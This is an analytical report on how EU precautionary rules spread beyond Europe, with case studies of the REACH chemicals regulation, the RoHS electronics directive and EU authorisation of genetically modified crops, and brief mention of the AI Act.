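# When European precautionary technology rules spread globally and when they stayed isolated

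## Precautionary rules and the ways they spread

The European Union restricts many products before anyone has proved them harmful. Its chemicals regulation, REACH (2006), requires companies to register substances and supply safety data. Its rules on genetically modified (GM) crops forbid planting or sale without authorisation. Its AI Act (2024) places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and extra duties on providers of the most capable ones. All three laws bind foreign companies that sell into the EU, but their effects elsewhere differ. Chemical producers and lawmakers in much of the world adjusted to the European rules, while most large growers of GM crops outside Europe carried on as before. The AI Act's effect elsewhere is still unclear, which matters because companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading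 models.

### What makes a rule precautionary

The EC Treaty mentioned the precautionary principle once, in its provisions on the environment, and did not define it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set conditions for using it. Officials may invoke the principle only when they have identified potentially dangerous effects of a product or process and a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Ordinary regulation can deal with risks that scientists can already measure well. Once the conditions are met, whether to act is a political decision about how much risk a society will accept.

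Officials may impose a ban, set provisional limits, tighten controls, fund research, publish a warning or decide to do nothing. The Commission wrote that a total ban would be disproportionate in some cases and the only possible response in others. Whatever officials choose must fit the level of protection they want, treat comparable cases alike and stay open to revision. The measures are provisional but have no deadline. They last as long as the science is inconclusive and the risk seems too high.

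EU law presumes that drugs, pesticides and food additives are hazardous until the business has done the scientific work to show otherwise. The Commission declined to make that a general rule. For other products, a consumer or a public authority may have to demonstrate the danger, and legislators decide case by case whether to shift the burden of proof to the producer. Here, a precautionary rule means one that restricts a product, or requires its maker to show evidence of safety, before anyone has proved harm.

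The contrast between precautionary and cost-benefit regulation is often overstated. The Commission requires officials to compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, with an economic analysis where one is feasible. But it also allows considerations that such an analysis tends to omit, such as public acceptability, and gives health protection more weight than economic considerations. American agencies face a tighter test, according to the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2014) in *Exporting Standards*: they must first quantify a risk and find it unreasonable, then show that a rule's benefits outweigh its costs. Suppose animal studies suggest that a plastic softener damages fertility, but nobody can estimate how many people it would affect. An American agency would struggle to quantify the benefits of restricting it, whereas the Commission could restrict it while research continued.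 The American test is therefore better at preventing needless rules but more likely to miss real dangers. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) describes a milder difference: both sides analyse costs and benefits, but the practice is newer and less entrenched in the EU.

### Four things people call the Brussels effect

Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU through market incentives, without a treaty or coercion. Other writers have used it for almost any European influence on foreign law or business. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* sorts these uses into four kinds, but a slightly different division suits this report better.

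EU law often applies directly to foreign companies that sell into the EU or whose conduct has effects there. A 2008 directive, as first written, required an airline flying from San Francisco to London to hold emission permits for the whole journey, although by one calculation only nine per cent of the emissions occurred in EU airspace. This is extraterritorial scope and not yet the spread of a rule, because the airline is obeying a law that applies to it.

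EU rules can spread through companies that follow them in places where no law requires it. Dow Chemical, for instance, announced that all its production would meet REACH, wherever it sold the goods. Lawyers call this the de facto Brussels effect.

*Copying by governments.* Legislatures outside Europe have copied significant parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law. This spread through legislation is called the de jure effect. Greenleaf separately counts international agreements that bring EU standards into national laws indirectly, but these also lead to national rules modeled on European ones.

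Similar rules can be a coincidence, because governments that face the same problem may reach similar answers independently. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that China had adopted some AI rules while the EU's act was still a draft. Any resemblance between those rules and the finished act is therefore poor evidence of copying.

Some of the dispute over the Brussels effect comes from confusing these different ways that rules spread. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), a think-tank report that opposes EU-style AI rules, describes the whole effect as coercion through extraterritorial enforcement and trade dependence. Bradford concedes that foreign companies often adjust reluctantly, but she denies that the EU coerces them, since they are free to refuse and give up the European market.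 Even if extraterritorial enforcement is coercive, it doesn't explain why a company would change what it sells outside Europe, where the EU has nothing to enforce.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford's theory is meant to hold for any jurisdiction, though she thinks that only the EU currently meets all five of its conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A case where it is missing |
|---|---|---|
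| Market size | Access is worth more to the seller than the cost of adjusting | US carmakers sold virtually no cars in the EU, and its rules on scrapped vehicles barely affected them |
| Regulatory capacity | Officials have the expertise to write rules and the power to fine or exclude violators | Many fast-growing Asian economies, as Bradford saw them in 2014 |
| Strict standards | The political will exists to adopt the most demanding rule | Corporate tax, on which EU member states disagree |
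| Inelastic targets | Those whom the rule affects cannot escape it by moving | A tax on financial trades, which traders could take to another city |
| Non-divisibility | One version for all markets is cheaper than several, or the only feasible course | DVDs, which distributors code by region |

Strictness matters because a product that meets the strictest rule will usually meet laxer ones too, so a lenient government cannot undo a strict rule's effect by passing a weaker one. The United States had the stricter consumer and environmental rules until the 1980s, and European firms adjusted to them. European consumers are also an inelastic target for regulation, meaning one that changes little when rules raise costs. They stay in Europe whatever the EU does to product rules, and a company that sells to them cannot escape those rules by moving its headquarters.

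Size, capacity, strictness and inelasticity give the EU power only over what foreign companies sell in Europe. Whether its rules spread to other markets depends on non-divisibility, which Bradford considers the most important part of the explanation. Sometimes the law makes division impossible. When the Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the companies could not merge anywhere, although American authorities had cleared the deal, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Division can also be technically difficult, as when an internet company cannot easily isolate the data it collects in Europe. Perhaps most often, a second production line costs more than it saves. Companies may also want a single global brand, or may not want to tell customers elsewhere that Europeans get better protection. These obstacles can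 change, and Bradford expected technology companies to find ways of dividing their services once regulation gave them a reason to.

### What Vogel and Drezner add

Bradford built on the work of the political scientist David Vogel, who introduced the "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California's large market and strict environmental rules had at times set the standard for other American states, and Vogel argued that countries could influence one another in the same way. Vogel and Kagan (2002) explain in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* that exporters who have paid to meet the strict rules of a rich foreign market want their own government to adopt similar ones. Exporters could then make more uniform products, and local rivals who do not export would have to bear the cost too. Environmental groups want the same law for other reasons, so the two lobby together. By 2013 Vogel,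 writing for the Scholars Strategy Network (2013), argued that global influence over health, safety and environmental rules had passed from the United States to the European Union.

Vogel and Kagan expect strict rules to spread when they govern products rather than the way people make them, when the strict market is large relative to the other country's, when the change costs little compared with the value of access, and when a country's main export market is markedly stricter than its own. The distinction between products and production matters because steel from a dirty furnace is the same as steel from a clean one, so buyers have no reason to care how it was made and producers have no reason to change. Cost seems to matter at least as much. Vogel and Kagan report a comparison by Sebastian Princen of two European trade measures. A ban on furs from animals caught in leg-hold traps led to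 stricter rules in Canada and, to a lesser degree, the United States. When Europe banned beef from cattle treated with hormones, the United States kept its rules and lost an important export market. The change was cheap for trappers but expensive for ranchers. Since the fur ban concerned a method of production, it also suggests that Vogel's product condition is a tendency rather than a strict requirement.

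*Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* found statistical evidence consistent with strict rules spreading through trade. Developing countries that export cars and parts to strict markets tend to have stricter emission standards at home. This is a correlation, and it concerns only laws. Bradford criticizes the older literature for looking only at laws and so missing companies that followed the stricter rule even though their governments changed nothing.

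Daniel Drezner, a scholar of international politics, argued in *Globalization, harmonization, and competition* (2005) that the spread of a standard depends on whether the great powers agree on it. By great powers he meant governments that regulate large markets, at that time the United States and the EU. When they agree, the rest of the world harmonises with their standard. When they disagree, each recruits allies for its own standard, and countries converge on two or more rival models. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), he called agreement among the great powers a "necessary and sufficient condition" for effective global governance of any issue that crosses borders. Whether they agree depends on how hard it would be for each to change its existing rules. Change is hardest where the affected groups cannot easily move to another line of business and so fight it politically.

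Immobility therefore has opposite effects in the two theories. Bradford argues that immobile consumers make it hard for companies to escape a European rule, while Drezner argues that immobile farmers, biotechnology firms and consumer groups make it hard for governments to agree on a common one. These claims are compatible as long as hers concerns companies and his concerns governments, since an exporter may follow the EU rule while its own government opposes it. They conflict when Bradford adds that, if her conditions hold, rival standards between equal powers do not arise and the stricter regulator prevails. Drezner saw a stalemate over GM crops, while Bradford pointed to American farmers who planted only EU-approved varieties.

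### What counts as spread

Because one case can be read in two such different ways, we need a clear test. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* uses "Brussels effect" only for EU rules that become worldwide standards through the pull of the European market, and rightly treats influence abroad alone as a weaker effect. But this definition leaves no room for partial spread, which is what happens in most real cases.

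An EU rule has spread through companies when it leads producers to change what they make, sell or do outside Europe even though no law there requires the change. Complying only for European sales does not count, and neither does a practice the company already followed. Good evidence would be a change soon after the rule took effect, a company's own account of its reasons, or a difference between firms that sell in Europe and similar firms that do not. A rule has spread through law when another government enacts a binding rule modelled on it. Borrowed definitions or an official acknowledgement can show that connection. A bill that never passes is evidence only of interest in adopting a similar rule.

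A rule is isolated when foreign producers either stop selling in Europe or keep a separate version for it, and the main producing countries don't change their own laws. The countries that make most of the product should count most in judging whether a rule has spread. If ten countries copied the AI Act exactly but had no authority over any company building the most capable models, little would change about how those models are built. A rule can also spread in part. Siegmann and Anderljung forecast in 2022 that some duties in the draft AI Act, such as risk management and record-keeping, were more likely than others to spread through companies.

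### The argument for global spread

The reasons for expecting an EU rule to spread can now go into a single argument:

1. Producers will not leave the EU market because of the rule.
2. The rule requires more of them than they already do.
3. Keeping a separate European version costs them more than selling one version everywhere.
4. The EU enforces the rule.
5. No rival power blocks its spread.
6. Other governments gain by copying it.

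Premises 1 to 4 concern companies, premise 6 concerns laws, and premise 5 concerns both, because a hostile government can pressure both its own firms and other countries that are considering copying the rule. If premises 1 to 5 are true, producers will apply the rule outside Europe. If premises 5 and 6 are true, there is reason to expect similar laws elsewhere.

The company half of the argument requires all five premises to hold. If each were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, all five would hold about one time in three. But they are not independent, because the strictness of a rule affects several of them. Premise 1 requires that *E*, a company's profit in the EU before it pays for compliance, exceed *C*, the cost of complying there. Premise 3 requires that *F*, the cost of maintaining a separate European version, exceed *L*, the profit the company would lose elsewhere by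 selling the European version to everyone. A stricter rule makes premise 2 more likely to hold, but it tends to raise *C* and *L*, which makes premises 1 and 3 less likely to hold. Moderately demanding rules may therefore be the most likely to spread.

*F* depends largely on when in development the two versions separate, or fork. Siegmann and Anderljung expected early forks to be expensive, because a developer who changes a fundamental feature at the start may have to maintain two sets of technology in parallel. Switching off a feature for European users at the end of development costs far less.

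Fewer conditions have to hold for a rule to spread through law than through companies' own practices. A government may copy a rule that companies follow only in Europe, because it thinks the rule is well designed, or because the EU has promoted it in international bodies or attached it to a trade agreement. If companies already comply everywhere, the government has another reason to copy the rule, since a similar domestic law would add little to their costs. If premise 3 fails, only this last reason no longer applies.

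## How EU chemical rules spread

Chemicals are the usual example of European rules that went global, and two EU laws matter most. REACH covers nearly every chemical substance and mainly requires companies to supply information. The RoHS directive limits the amount of lead, cadmium and a few other hazardous substances in electrical equipment. The clearest changes to products outside Europe followed RoHS. REACH had more influence on foreign legislation, although several laws that people call copies of it leave out its main requirement.

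### What REACH requires

Older European rules did not require companies to test substances already on sale in 1981, which made up most of the chemicals in use. *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as REACH, ended that exemption. It makes manufacturers, importers and industrial users responsible for ensuring that their substances do not harm people or the environment, and it cites the precautionary principle as its basis.

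A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance in a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Under Article 5 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006*, headed "No data, no market", a company without a registration may not make or sell the substance in the EU. The threshold applies to each company separately, so twenty importers could each bring in 0.9 tonnes a year, 18 tonnes in total, without any of them having to register.

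In a registration file, a company identifies the substance and its uses, classifies its hazards, explains how to handle it safely and summarises the supporting studies. The data requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. From 10 tonnes the company must also write a chemical safety report, and from 100 tonnes it must propose longer and more expensive tests, which ECHA reviews beforehand. Companies that register the same substance normally submit one shared set of studies, partly to avoid repeating tests on animals. Polymers, which include most plastics, are exempt from registration, but a company may have to register the smaller molecules from which it builds them. Separate laws cover medicines and food additives, and substances used only for product research are exempt from registration for five years.

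The EU phased in registration, and the last deadline for substances already on the market was 31 May 2018, according to the European Parliament's summary. The cost was disputed from the start. *Influence of the EU Chemicals Regulation on the US Policy Reform Debate* (Heyen, 2012) cites a Commission estimate of €2.3 billion over eleven years and industry-financed estimates of up to €10 billion. A later evaluation put the cost of the first registration period alone at €2.1 billion.

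ECHA then checks a share of the companies' files for completeness and quality, while national agencies examine selected substances in more depth, according to *EU REACH*, the American government's guide for exporters. The most dangerous substances go onto a candidate list of "substances of very high concern", which includes chemicals that cause cancer, damage fertility or accumulate in the body. The list had 253 entries on 4 February 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to list of substances* (2026). Some entries cover whole groups of chemicals.

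A candidate substance may later move to the authorisation list. SpecialChem's *ECHA adds three hazardous chemicals to Candidate List* (2025) explains that companies then cannot use it unless the Commission approves their application. The aim is for such substances to be "progressively replaced" where feasible alternatives exist, according to the European Commission's *REACH Regulation*. Authorisation governs only use inside the EU, which leaves a large gap for foreign producers. A factory in Thailand can mould a chair with a plasticiser from the authorisation list and ship it to Germany, while a German factory would need permission to make the same chair.

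Restrictions can close that gap because they limit or ban a substance in particular uses and can apply to imported goods as well as European ones. In November 2026 ECHA backed a far-reaching restriction on PFAS, a large family of very persistent fluorinated chemicals, according to dpa-AFX's *EU-Behörde schlägt neue Regeln für Ewigkeitschemikalien vor* (2026). ECHA only advises the Commission and the member states, which make the decision.

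Sellers of finished goods have to disclose candidate substances even if the substances are not restricted. Anyone who supplies an object that contains more than 0.1 per cent of one by weight must name it to business customers and, within 45 days of being asked, to consumers. The percentage applies to each component. Suppose a bicycle weighs 12 kilograms and one of its rubber grips weighs 100 grams, of which two grams are a listed plasticiser. The plasticiser makes up less than 0.02 per cent of the bicycle but two per cent of the grip, so the seller must disclose it. Importers must also notify ECHA if they bring in more than a tonne of the substance a year in such components. With two of these grips per bicycle, that would take more than 250,000 bicycles. Importers are exempt in some cases, for instance if they can rule out any exposure. From January 2021, suppliers also had to report goods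 with candidate substances to an ECHA database, as the German electrical industry association ZVEI (2020) told its members.

### RoHS and its limits

The EU adopted RoHS in 2003 and applied it from July 2006. The first version restricted lead, mercury, cadmium, hexavalent chromium and two families of flame retardants. The current directive dates from 2011, and the Commission later added four phthalates used to soften plastic. The limit is 0.01 per cent by weight for cadmium and 0.1 per cent for every other substance.

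These percentages apply to each "homogeneous material", meaning a material that cannot be separated further by unscrewing, cutting or grinding. In a phone charger, the casing, the wire's insulation and each dot of solder count separately. Traditional solder is about 37 per cent lead. One gram of it in a one-kilogram device would make the device only 0.037 per cent lead, which is below the limit, but the solder itself would contain 370 times the limit. The directive allows exemptions where no good substitute exists, as for some solders that must withstand high temperatures. Exemptions expire unless the Commission renews them. The manufacturer compiles a technical file, declares that the product conforms and puts the CE mark on it, without needing official approval in advance.

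RoHS required companies that used lead solder to change their products, whereas a company that registers a solvent under REACH goes on selling the same solvent in Europe and elsewhere. Identical European and American versions of the solvent are therefore not evidence that REACH has spread. Better evidence would be a company that removed a listed substance from its products worldwide, or that started asking all its suppliers about such substances, including those whose parts never reach Europe.

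### One exporter's route to the European market

Suppose a bicycle manufacturer in Taiwan exports bicycles, battery-powered lamps and its own brand of chain oil to the EU. ECHA's *Do you export to the European Union?* (2016) says that, "strictly speaking," exporters have no responsibilities under REACH. The duties fall on the European customer who imports the goods. But the customer needs information that only the manufacturer has, and the leaflet warns that exporters must help if they want to keep trading.

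The chain oil is a mixture, so each ingredient counts separately. If the company ships a single importer 60 tonnes a year, made up of 56 tonnes of base oil, 3.7 tonnes of an anti-wear additive and 0.3 tonnes of dye, the base oil needs the data required for 10 tonnes and above, the additive needs the smaller set required for one tonne and above, and the dye needs no registration. With a dozen European distributors, the work would multiply, because each would be an importer with its own duties and would need to know the recipe.

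The company can avoid this by appointing an "only representative", a person or firm based in the EU that takes over the importers' duties. The Irish regulator's guide, HSA's *Only Representatives (ORs)*, explains that the representative prepares the registration for all the European importers, who then count only as users of the chemical. It must record how much each customer buys. Before registering, it has to ask ECHA whether another company has already registered the substance, a step that DGUV's *Registration* links to sharing data and avoiding animal tests. If one has, the representative normally joins the existing group, pays for a share of the studies and files only the details specific to its client.

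Many foreign producers take this route. ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) counted 9,167 registrations by only representatives, 14,028 by importers and 7,630 by companies that only manufactured inside the EU. For a more recent five-year period, CIRS Group's *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations* put the combined share of importers and only representatives at 81 per cent. REACH has therefore affected foreign supply chains extensively, but these figures cover only compliance for European sales, which does not count as the rules spreading.

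The bicycles are harder, because the manufacturer buys most of the parts. It has to ask the makers of the grips, tyres, cable sleeves, saddle and paint whether any component contains a candidate substance above 0.1 per cent, which one, and what a user needs to know to handle it safely. The grip maker may have to ask its rubber supplier the same questions. ECHA's *Requirements for substances in articles* (2017) warns that laboratory tests may be ambiguous or very costly, and recommends communication along the supply chain instead. A European seller's duty to disclose applies even if it does not know that the substance is there. ECHA usually adds to the list of candidate substances twice a year, so the manufacturer has to keep asking.

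The lamps have to meet RoHS, so the manufacturer needs declarations from the makers of the circuit boards, wires and casings, and perhaps tests of the riskier materials. If a supplier still uses lead solder, the manufacturer must get it to change or find another supplier. Compliance can then easily extend beyond Europe, because a supplier that changes its solder for one customer may find it simplest to use the new solder on all its boards, including those for lamps that will never leave Taiwan. But a supplier can also run two lines, and the maker of the grips can disclose its plasticiser and keep using it.

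### Companies that changed their products

In late 2001 the Dutch authorities held up about 1.3 million Sony PlayStation consoles because the cables contained more cadmium than Dutch law allowed. Sony replaced the cables. It then set group-wide limits on hazardous substances, began auditing suppliers around the world and bought only from those that passed. The Dutch limit was national and older than RoHS, but it was a European product rule of the same type. The timing and scope of Sony's response make this one of the better-documented cases of such rules spreading through companies.

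Apple's record is more mixed. When RoHS took effect in July 2006, Apple stopped selling a few older products in Europe, including its iSight camera, but went on selling them elsewhere. This split between markets was short-lived because the products were near the end of their lives. In an open letter in May 2007, the chief executive, Steve Jobs, wrote that all Apple products worldwide complied with RoHS. He added that the company had restricted or banned most of the substances before the directive. If so, RoHS explains only the deadline and the last part of the change.

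Japanese electronics companies had begun to abandon lead before the EU's RoHS directive required it. Matsushita, the maker of Panasonic, was selling a MiniDisc player with lead-free solder in 1998. Japanese law on recycling appliances and competition over environmental reputation were already pushing companies to make the change. RoHS probably made the most difference to companies that had no such plans, and to the thousands of component makers that would otherwise have had to supply both leaded and lead-free parts for many years.

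The evidence for REACH is thinner. Dow promised that all its production would meet the regulation, which is evidence of a global policy. But registration alone changes no formula, so it is unclear from the promise how many products Dow altered. Pasquier (2022), in *Europe's "REACH" for Leadership in Global Governance*, makes the strongest claim, that REACH became the de facto standard of compliance for international chemical companies. Pasquier, a former chemical company lawyer, interviewed people in industry, government and advocacy in Europe and the United States. Such interviews are a good way to find out which law companies treat as their benchmark, but less good for establishing how many substances disappeared from products sold in a country such as Brazil.

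Nobody seems to have the data that would settle the question for REACH. Heyen tried to find out how much of the American producers' range REACH covered, but a representative of the German chemical industry association confirmed that no such dataset existed, and Dow replied that individual companies regard the information as confidential. Christen, Meyer and colleagues reviewed the wider economic literature in *The Brussels Effect 2.0* (2022) and concluded that voluntary alignment with EU rules is often only partial. The evidence for REACH consists of a plausible mechanism and testimony from insiders, whereas RoHS has dated changes in actual products, although it is unclear how much was already under way.

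### Foreign laws modelled on the two acts

Legislation is easier to trace. Tracy and Denison, of the American campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, compared three governments that followed the EU early in *Ripples of REACH* (2011). Other governments have acted since.

| Law | Taken from the EU | Left out or changed | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: UK REACH (2021) | The EU text, almost entire | A British agency and separate registrations in place of ECHA's | In force since January 2021 |
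| Turkey: KKDİK regulation (2017) | Registration from one tonne, evaluation, authorisation, restriction | Later deadlines, running in stages to 2030 after an extension in 2023 | In force since December 2017 |
| South Korea: Act on Registration and Evaluation of Chemicals (2013) | Registration with data by tonnage, evaluation, authorisation, restriction | Stages for existing substances run to 2030; until 2025 new ones needed registration from 0.1 tonnes | In force since January 2015 |
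| Taiwan: toxic chemicals act, as amended in 2013 | Registration of new and existing substances | Full data for only 106 existing substances; older permit system instead of EU-style authorisation | In force since December 2014 |
| Japan: Chemical Substances Control Law, as amended in 2009 | One-tonne threshold for reporting existing substances | Companies report only information they already have | Fully in force since April 2011 |
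| China: measures on new chemical substances (2010, replaced in 2020) | Data by tonnage before a new substance goes on sale | No general registration of substances already on the national inventory | Current version in force since January 2021 |
| China: measures on hazardous substances in electronics (2006, replaced in 2016) | The six original RoHS substances | At first only labels; limits for twelve types of product from 2019 | 2016 version in force since July 2016 |
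| California: Electronic Waste Recycling Act (2003) | RoHS limits on heavy metals | Only video displays; no limits on flame retardants | Limits in force since January 2007 |

California's act has the most explicit link. It bans the sale of displays that RoHS would keep off the European market because of their heavy metals. The state legislature referred to the EU directive instead of writing its own limits. The law is narrow and has no counterpart to REACH's duty to register substances.

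The closest copies of REACH are weaker evidence for the Brussels effect than they look. Britain already had the regulation when it left the EU and kept it. British law still requires importers to notify the authorities of candidate substances in finished goods, as HSE's *Notifying substances in articles* explains. But a country can copy REACH's "no data, no market" rule and still have little data on the chemicals on its market for years. Britain lost access to the data behind the European registrations. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* reports that most of the files submitted by the end of 2025 contained little data, because transitional rules gave companies more time, and that the regulator completed thirteen compliance checks that year.

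Turkey has been in a customs union with the EU since 1995 and has applied for membership, so treaty obligations explain part of why it copied EU chemical rules, though they may not explain all of it. Turkish officials also feared that companies would send chemicals to Turkey once the EU had restricted them, according to a trade-press report that Tracy and Denison quote. This motive differs from the one in Vogel's theory, in which exporters lobby for the strict foreign rule at home. A government that fears becoming a dumping ground might copy the rule even if it had no chemical exporters.

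Turkey's case also shows that a law described as "REACH-like" can differ greatly from REACH. The regulation that Turkey adopted in 2008 had the European one-tonne threshold and divided substances by tonnage, but it required hazard data only above 1,000 tonnes. Even then, companies had to submit only existing data that they could obtain through "reasonable efforts", so they did not have to run new tests. The regulation created an inventory with some hazard information, and Turkey did not adopt a real registration system until 2017.

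South Korea provides better evidence because the order of events helps separate European influence from domestic pressure. The environment ministry published its draft act in February 2011. Tracy and Denison found that its criteria for choosing substances that would need authorisation were virtually the same as the EU's, although the Korean ministry could nominate substances on its own. In August 2011 Korean health officials linked a series of deaths from lung disease to disinfectants used in humidifiers, and in September 2012 a leak of hydrofluoric acid in the city of Gumi killed five people. Parliament passed the act in 2013. The draft therefore included the European design before either scandal. The scandals probably explain why a law that industry disliked passed, and why the government later extended registration to far more existing substances. Without REACH, Korea would very likely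 have tightened its law anyway, but it would have been less likely to choose the same four steps.

The case for REACH's influence is weaker for other countries, since inventories and checks on new substances are older than REACH. Australia passed its act on notifying new chemicals in 1989. Canada compiled a list of the substances in use between 1984 and 1986, and anyone who wants to make or import a substance not on it must first submit data. The Canadian government receives about 500 such notifications a year and takes action on 15 to 20 substances, according to Derbenev (2020), in *Survey for Review of Chemical Management Regulatory Systems Worldwide*. Heyen notes that Canada decided in 1999 to screen the roughly 23,000 chemicals already in commerce, and that the screening identified 4,300 for further assessment. That decision came seven years before REACH, although Pasquier lists Canada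 among the countries for which REACH was a model.

China's measures belong partly to the same older tradition, but the 2010 version went further than the EU by requiring a minimum set of data for every new chemical, however small the quantity, and a risk assessment above one tonne. Chinese regulators may well have studied REACH while writing it, but they did not simply follow it, since their rules were stricter for new substances and omitted existing ones. Japan, which had regulated new chemicals since 1973, borrowed less. It adopted the one-tonne threshold and can virtually prohibit the worst substances except for approved uses, but companies do not have to run new tests just to file their reports.

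### The United States changes its law without adopting REACH

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put most of the burden on the government. A company with a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) but only had to hand over the data it already had, which gave it little incentive to test. According to a 2005 government audit cited by Heyen, only about 15 per cent of the notices included health and safety data. The EPA had 90 days to judge the other chemicals, mostly by comparing them with similar molecules. Regulating existing chemicals was even harder. In 1991 a court overturned most of the EPA's ban on asbestos because the agency had not shown that the ban was the least burdensome way to control the risk.

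By Vogel's logic, American exporters who had to produce data for REACH anyway should have wanted a similar law at home. Heyen examined testimony to Congress, position papers and correspondence with Dow, and found that they did not. The industry's main association wanted the EPA to pick out priority chemicals, while campaign groups wanted full data on all chemicals. The head of the soap and detergent makers' association advised legislators "don't do what Europe did". Heyen concluded that the business case for such a law was not strong enough. A rough calculation in the article suggests why. Sales to the EU amounted to some six per cent of American chemical production, and REACH applied to only about half of those sales. An American REACH would therefore have added costs to most of the industry's output, which had incurred none under the European law.

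Bills closer to the campaign groups' demands failed in 2010 and 2011. In 2016 Congress passed a bipartisan reform, the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. The EPA must now determine the risk of each new chemical before a company can sell it. It must also work through existing chemicals in order of priority, judge their risks without considering costs, and restrict those whose risks it finds unreasonable. It can order companies to run tests, and it no longer has to prove that a restriction is the least burdensome available.

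These are large changes, but they omit REACH's central requirement. American companies have no general duty to produce a set of safety data to keep an existing chemical on the market. The EPA has to choose a substance first, and Congress required it to have only twenty evaluations of high-priority substances under way by the end of 2019. In this respect the act is closer to what the industry association had proposed than to European law. If spreading means that a country adopts a binding rule modelled on the EU's, REACH did not spread to the United States.

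Pasquier nevertheless counts the reform among the changes that REACH triggered. A foreign law can start a reform without shaping its content, and REACH showed that a large economy could demand data on thousands of chemicals and keep its chemical industry. But the reform also had strong domestic causes. Congress's auditors put the EPA's chemicals programme on their list of high-risk government activities in January 2009. California and Maine had passed chemical laws in 2008, and more states were considering them. An industry facing a growing number of different state rules had good reason to prefer a single federal law, and the 2016 act limits what states can do once the EPA has acted. These domestic pressures explain both the timing and the content of the reform, whereas European influence explains at most the timing.

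European data can reach Americans without any change in American law. The European Chemicals Agency runs a public database of the hazard information that companies have registered. An American regulator or manufacturer can look up a solvent there even if nobody in the United States has had to test it.

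## How EU rules on genetically modified crops became isolated

EU law is stricter about GM crops than about chemicals, but it has had less effect abroad. Most chemicals need only registration before sale, whereas a GM seed or harvest needs official authorisation. Farmers planted a record amount of GM crops in 2025, nearly all of it outside Europe. Some parts of the European approach did spread, notably food labels and a precautionary international treaty, but they had little effect on what the largest growers plant.

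### Separate permits for growing and importing

EU law treats a plant as genetically modified if its genetic material has changed "in a way that does not occur naturally" through mating or recombination. Officials authorise a particular insertion of genes, called an event, which breeders can then cross into many varieties. Spanish farmers may plant 82 GM maize varieties, according to *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture (Guerrero, 2025). All of them carry the same event, MON810, which makes the plant produce a protein that kills corn borers.

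A company applies to the authorities of one member state and specifies the uses it wants. An application to grow a GM crop falls under a 2001 directive on releasing GM organisms into the environment, or under a 2003 regulation on GM food and feed if it also covers those uses. A company that only wants to ship harvested soybeans to Europe can apply under the 2003 regulation without seeking approval for cultivation. *When Law Governs Science* (Allmark, 2025) lists what an application must contain: a description of the inserted genes, a comparison of the plant's composition with a conventional plant's, tests for toxicity and allergies, and an environmental assessment where one applies.

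The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) then assesses the risks. The environmental questions are mostly about spilled grain if the beans will be crushed in a mill, but if farmers will sow the seed, EFSA also has to consider insects, wild relatives and neighbouring fields over many years. The Commission then drafts a decision based on EFSA's opinion, and the member states vote on it. They usually deadlock, which leaves the decision to the Commission. An authorisation lasts ten years.

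Companies now seldom apply to grow GM crops in the EU. The EU cleared T25, a herbicide-tolerant maize, for cultivation in 1998. When its owner, BASF, applied to renew the authorisation, it asked to cover only food and feed uses, and Epstein, Frenzel and colleagues (2025) assessed the application for EFSA on that basis. The Commission still grants import permits, and in June 2026 it renewed one for a cross between T25 and another GM maize (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1417*, 2026).

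Authorised products must remain traceable. Each seller must tell the next buyer in writing that the goods contain or come from a GM crop, and both must keep the record for five years. Food and feed must carry a label unless GM material makes up at most 0.9 per cent of each ingredient and its presence is accidental or technically unavoidable. If maize flour makes up five per cent of a biscuit and two per cent of that flour is GM, only 0.1 per cent of the biscuit is GM, but the manufacturer must still label it because the flour exceeds the threshold.

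The 0.9 per cent allowance covers only events that the EU has authorised. The tolerance for other events was originally zero, and in 2009 European ports turned away American soybean cargoes because of traces of unauthorised maize. Since 2011 the EU has tolerated up to 0.1 per cent of unauthorised material in feed if an application for authorisation is pending or the authorisation has expired.

The EU requires a label on oil from GM soybeans even if refining has removed all the modified DNA, but it does not require one on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed. Shoppers can therefore use labels to avoid GM cooking oil, but not to avoid products from animals raised on GM feed.

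Farmers who grow GM maize have further duties under national law. In Portugal, first-time growers must take an approved course, according to the *Relatório de Acompanhamento de 2025* (2026), the annual report of the food and veterinary authority, DGAV. Growers must also inform their neighbours and protect nearby fields from pollen, for instance with distance, border rows or later sowing. Farmers can pool their fields in a production zone, where only the plots at the edge need such protection, but everyone in the zone must label the harvest as GM. Inspectors sampled five conventional fields in 2025 and found no measurable GM maize MON810 in any.

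All eight growers the Portuguese inspectors interviewed thought the rules were easy to follow and the maize was profitable. All were experienced, so the survey missed any farmers the rules had put off. Still, it suggests that paperwork on the farm is not the main reason Europe grows so little GM maize.

### The halt in approvals

The EU had an authorisation procedure for GM crops from 1990 and used it several times. In March 1996 the British government acknowledged a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal human illness, which damaged public trust in official assurances about food. American GM soybeans, which the EU had approved for import, began arriving later that year. Supermarkets began to remove GM ingredients, and several member states banned crops that the EU had approved.

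After October 1998 the EU approved no new GM crops for more than five years, although it never passed a law suspending approvals. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new authorisations until the EU had rules on labelling and traceability. Together they had enough votes to do so, and applications stalled. The EU adopted the new rules in 2001 and 2003, and the halt ended in May 2004, when the Commission allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn. By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization.

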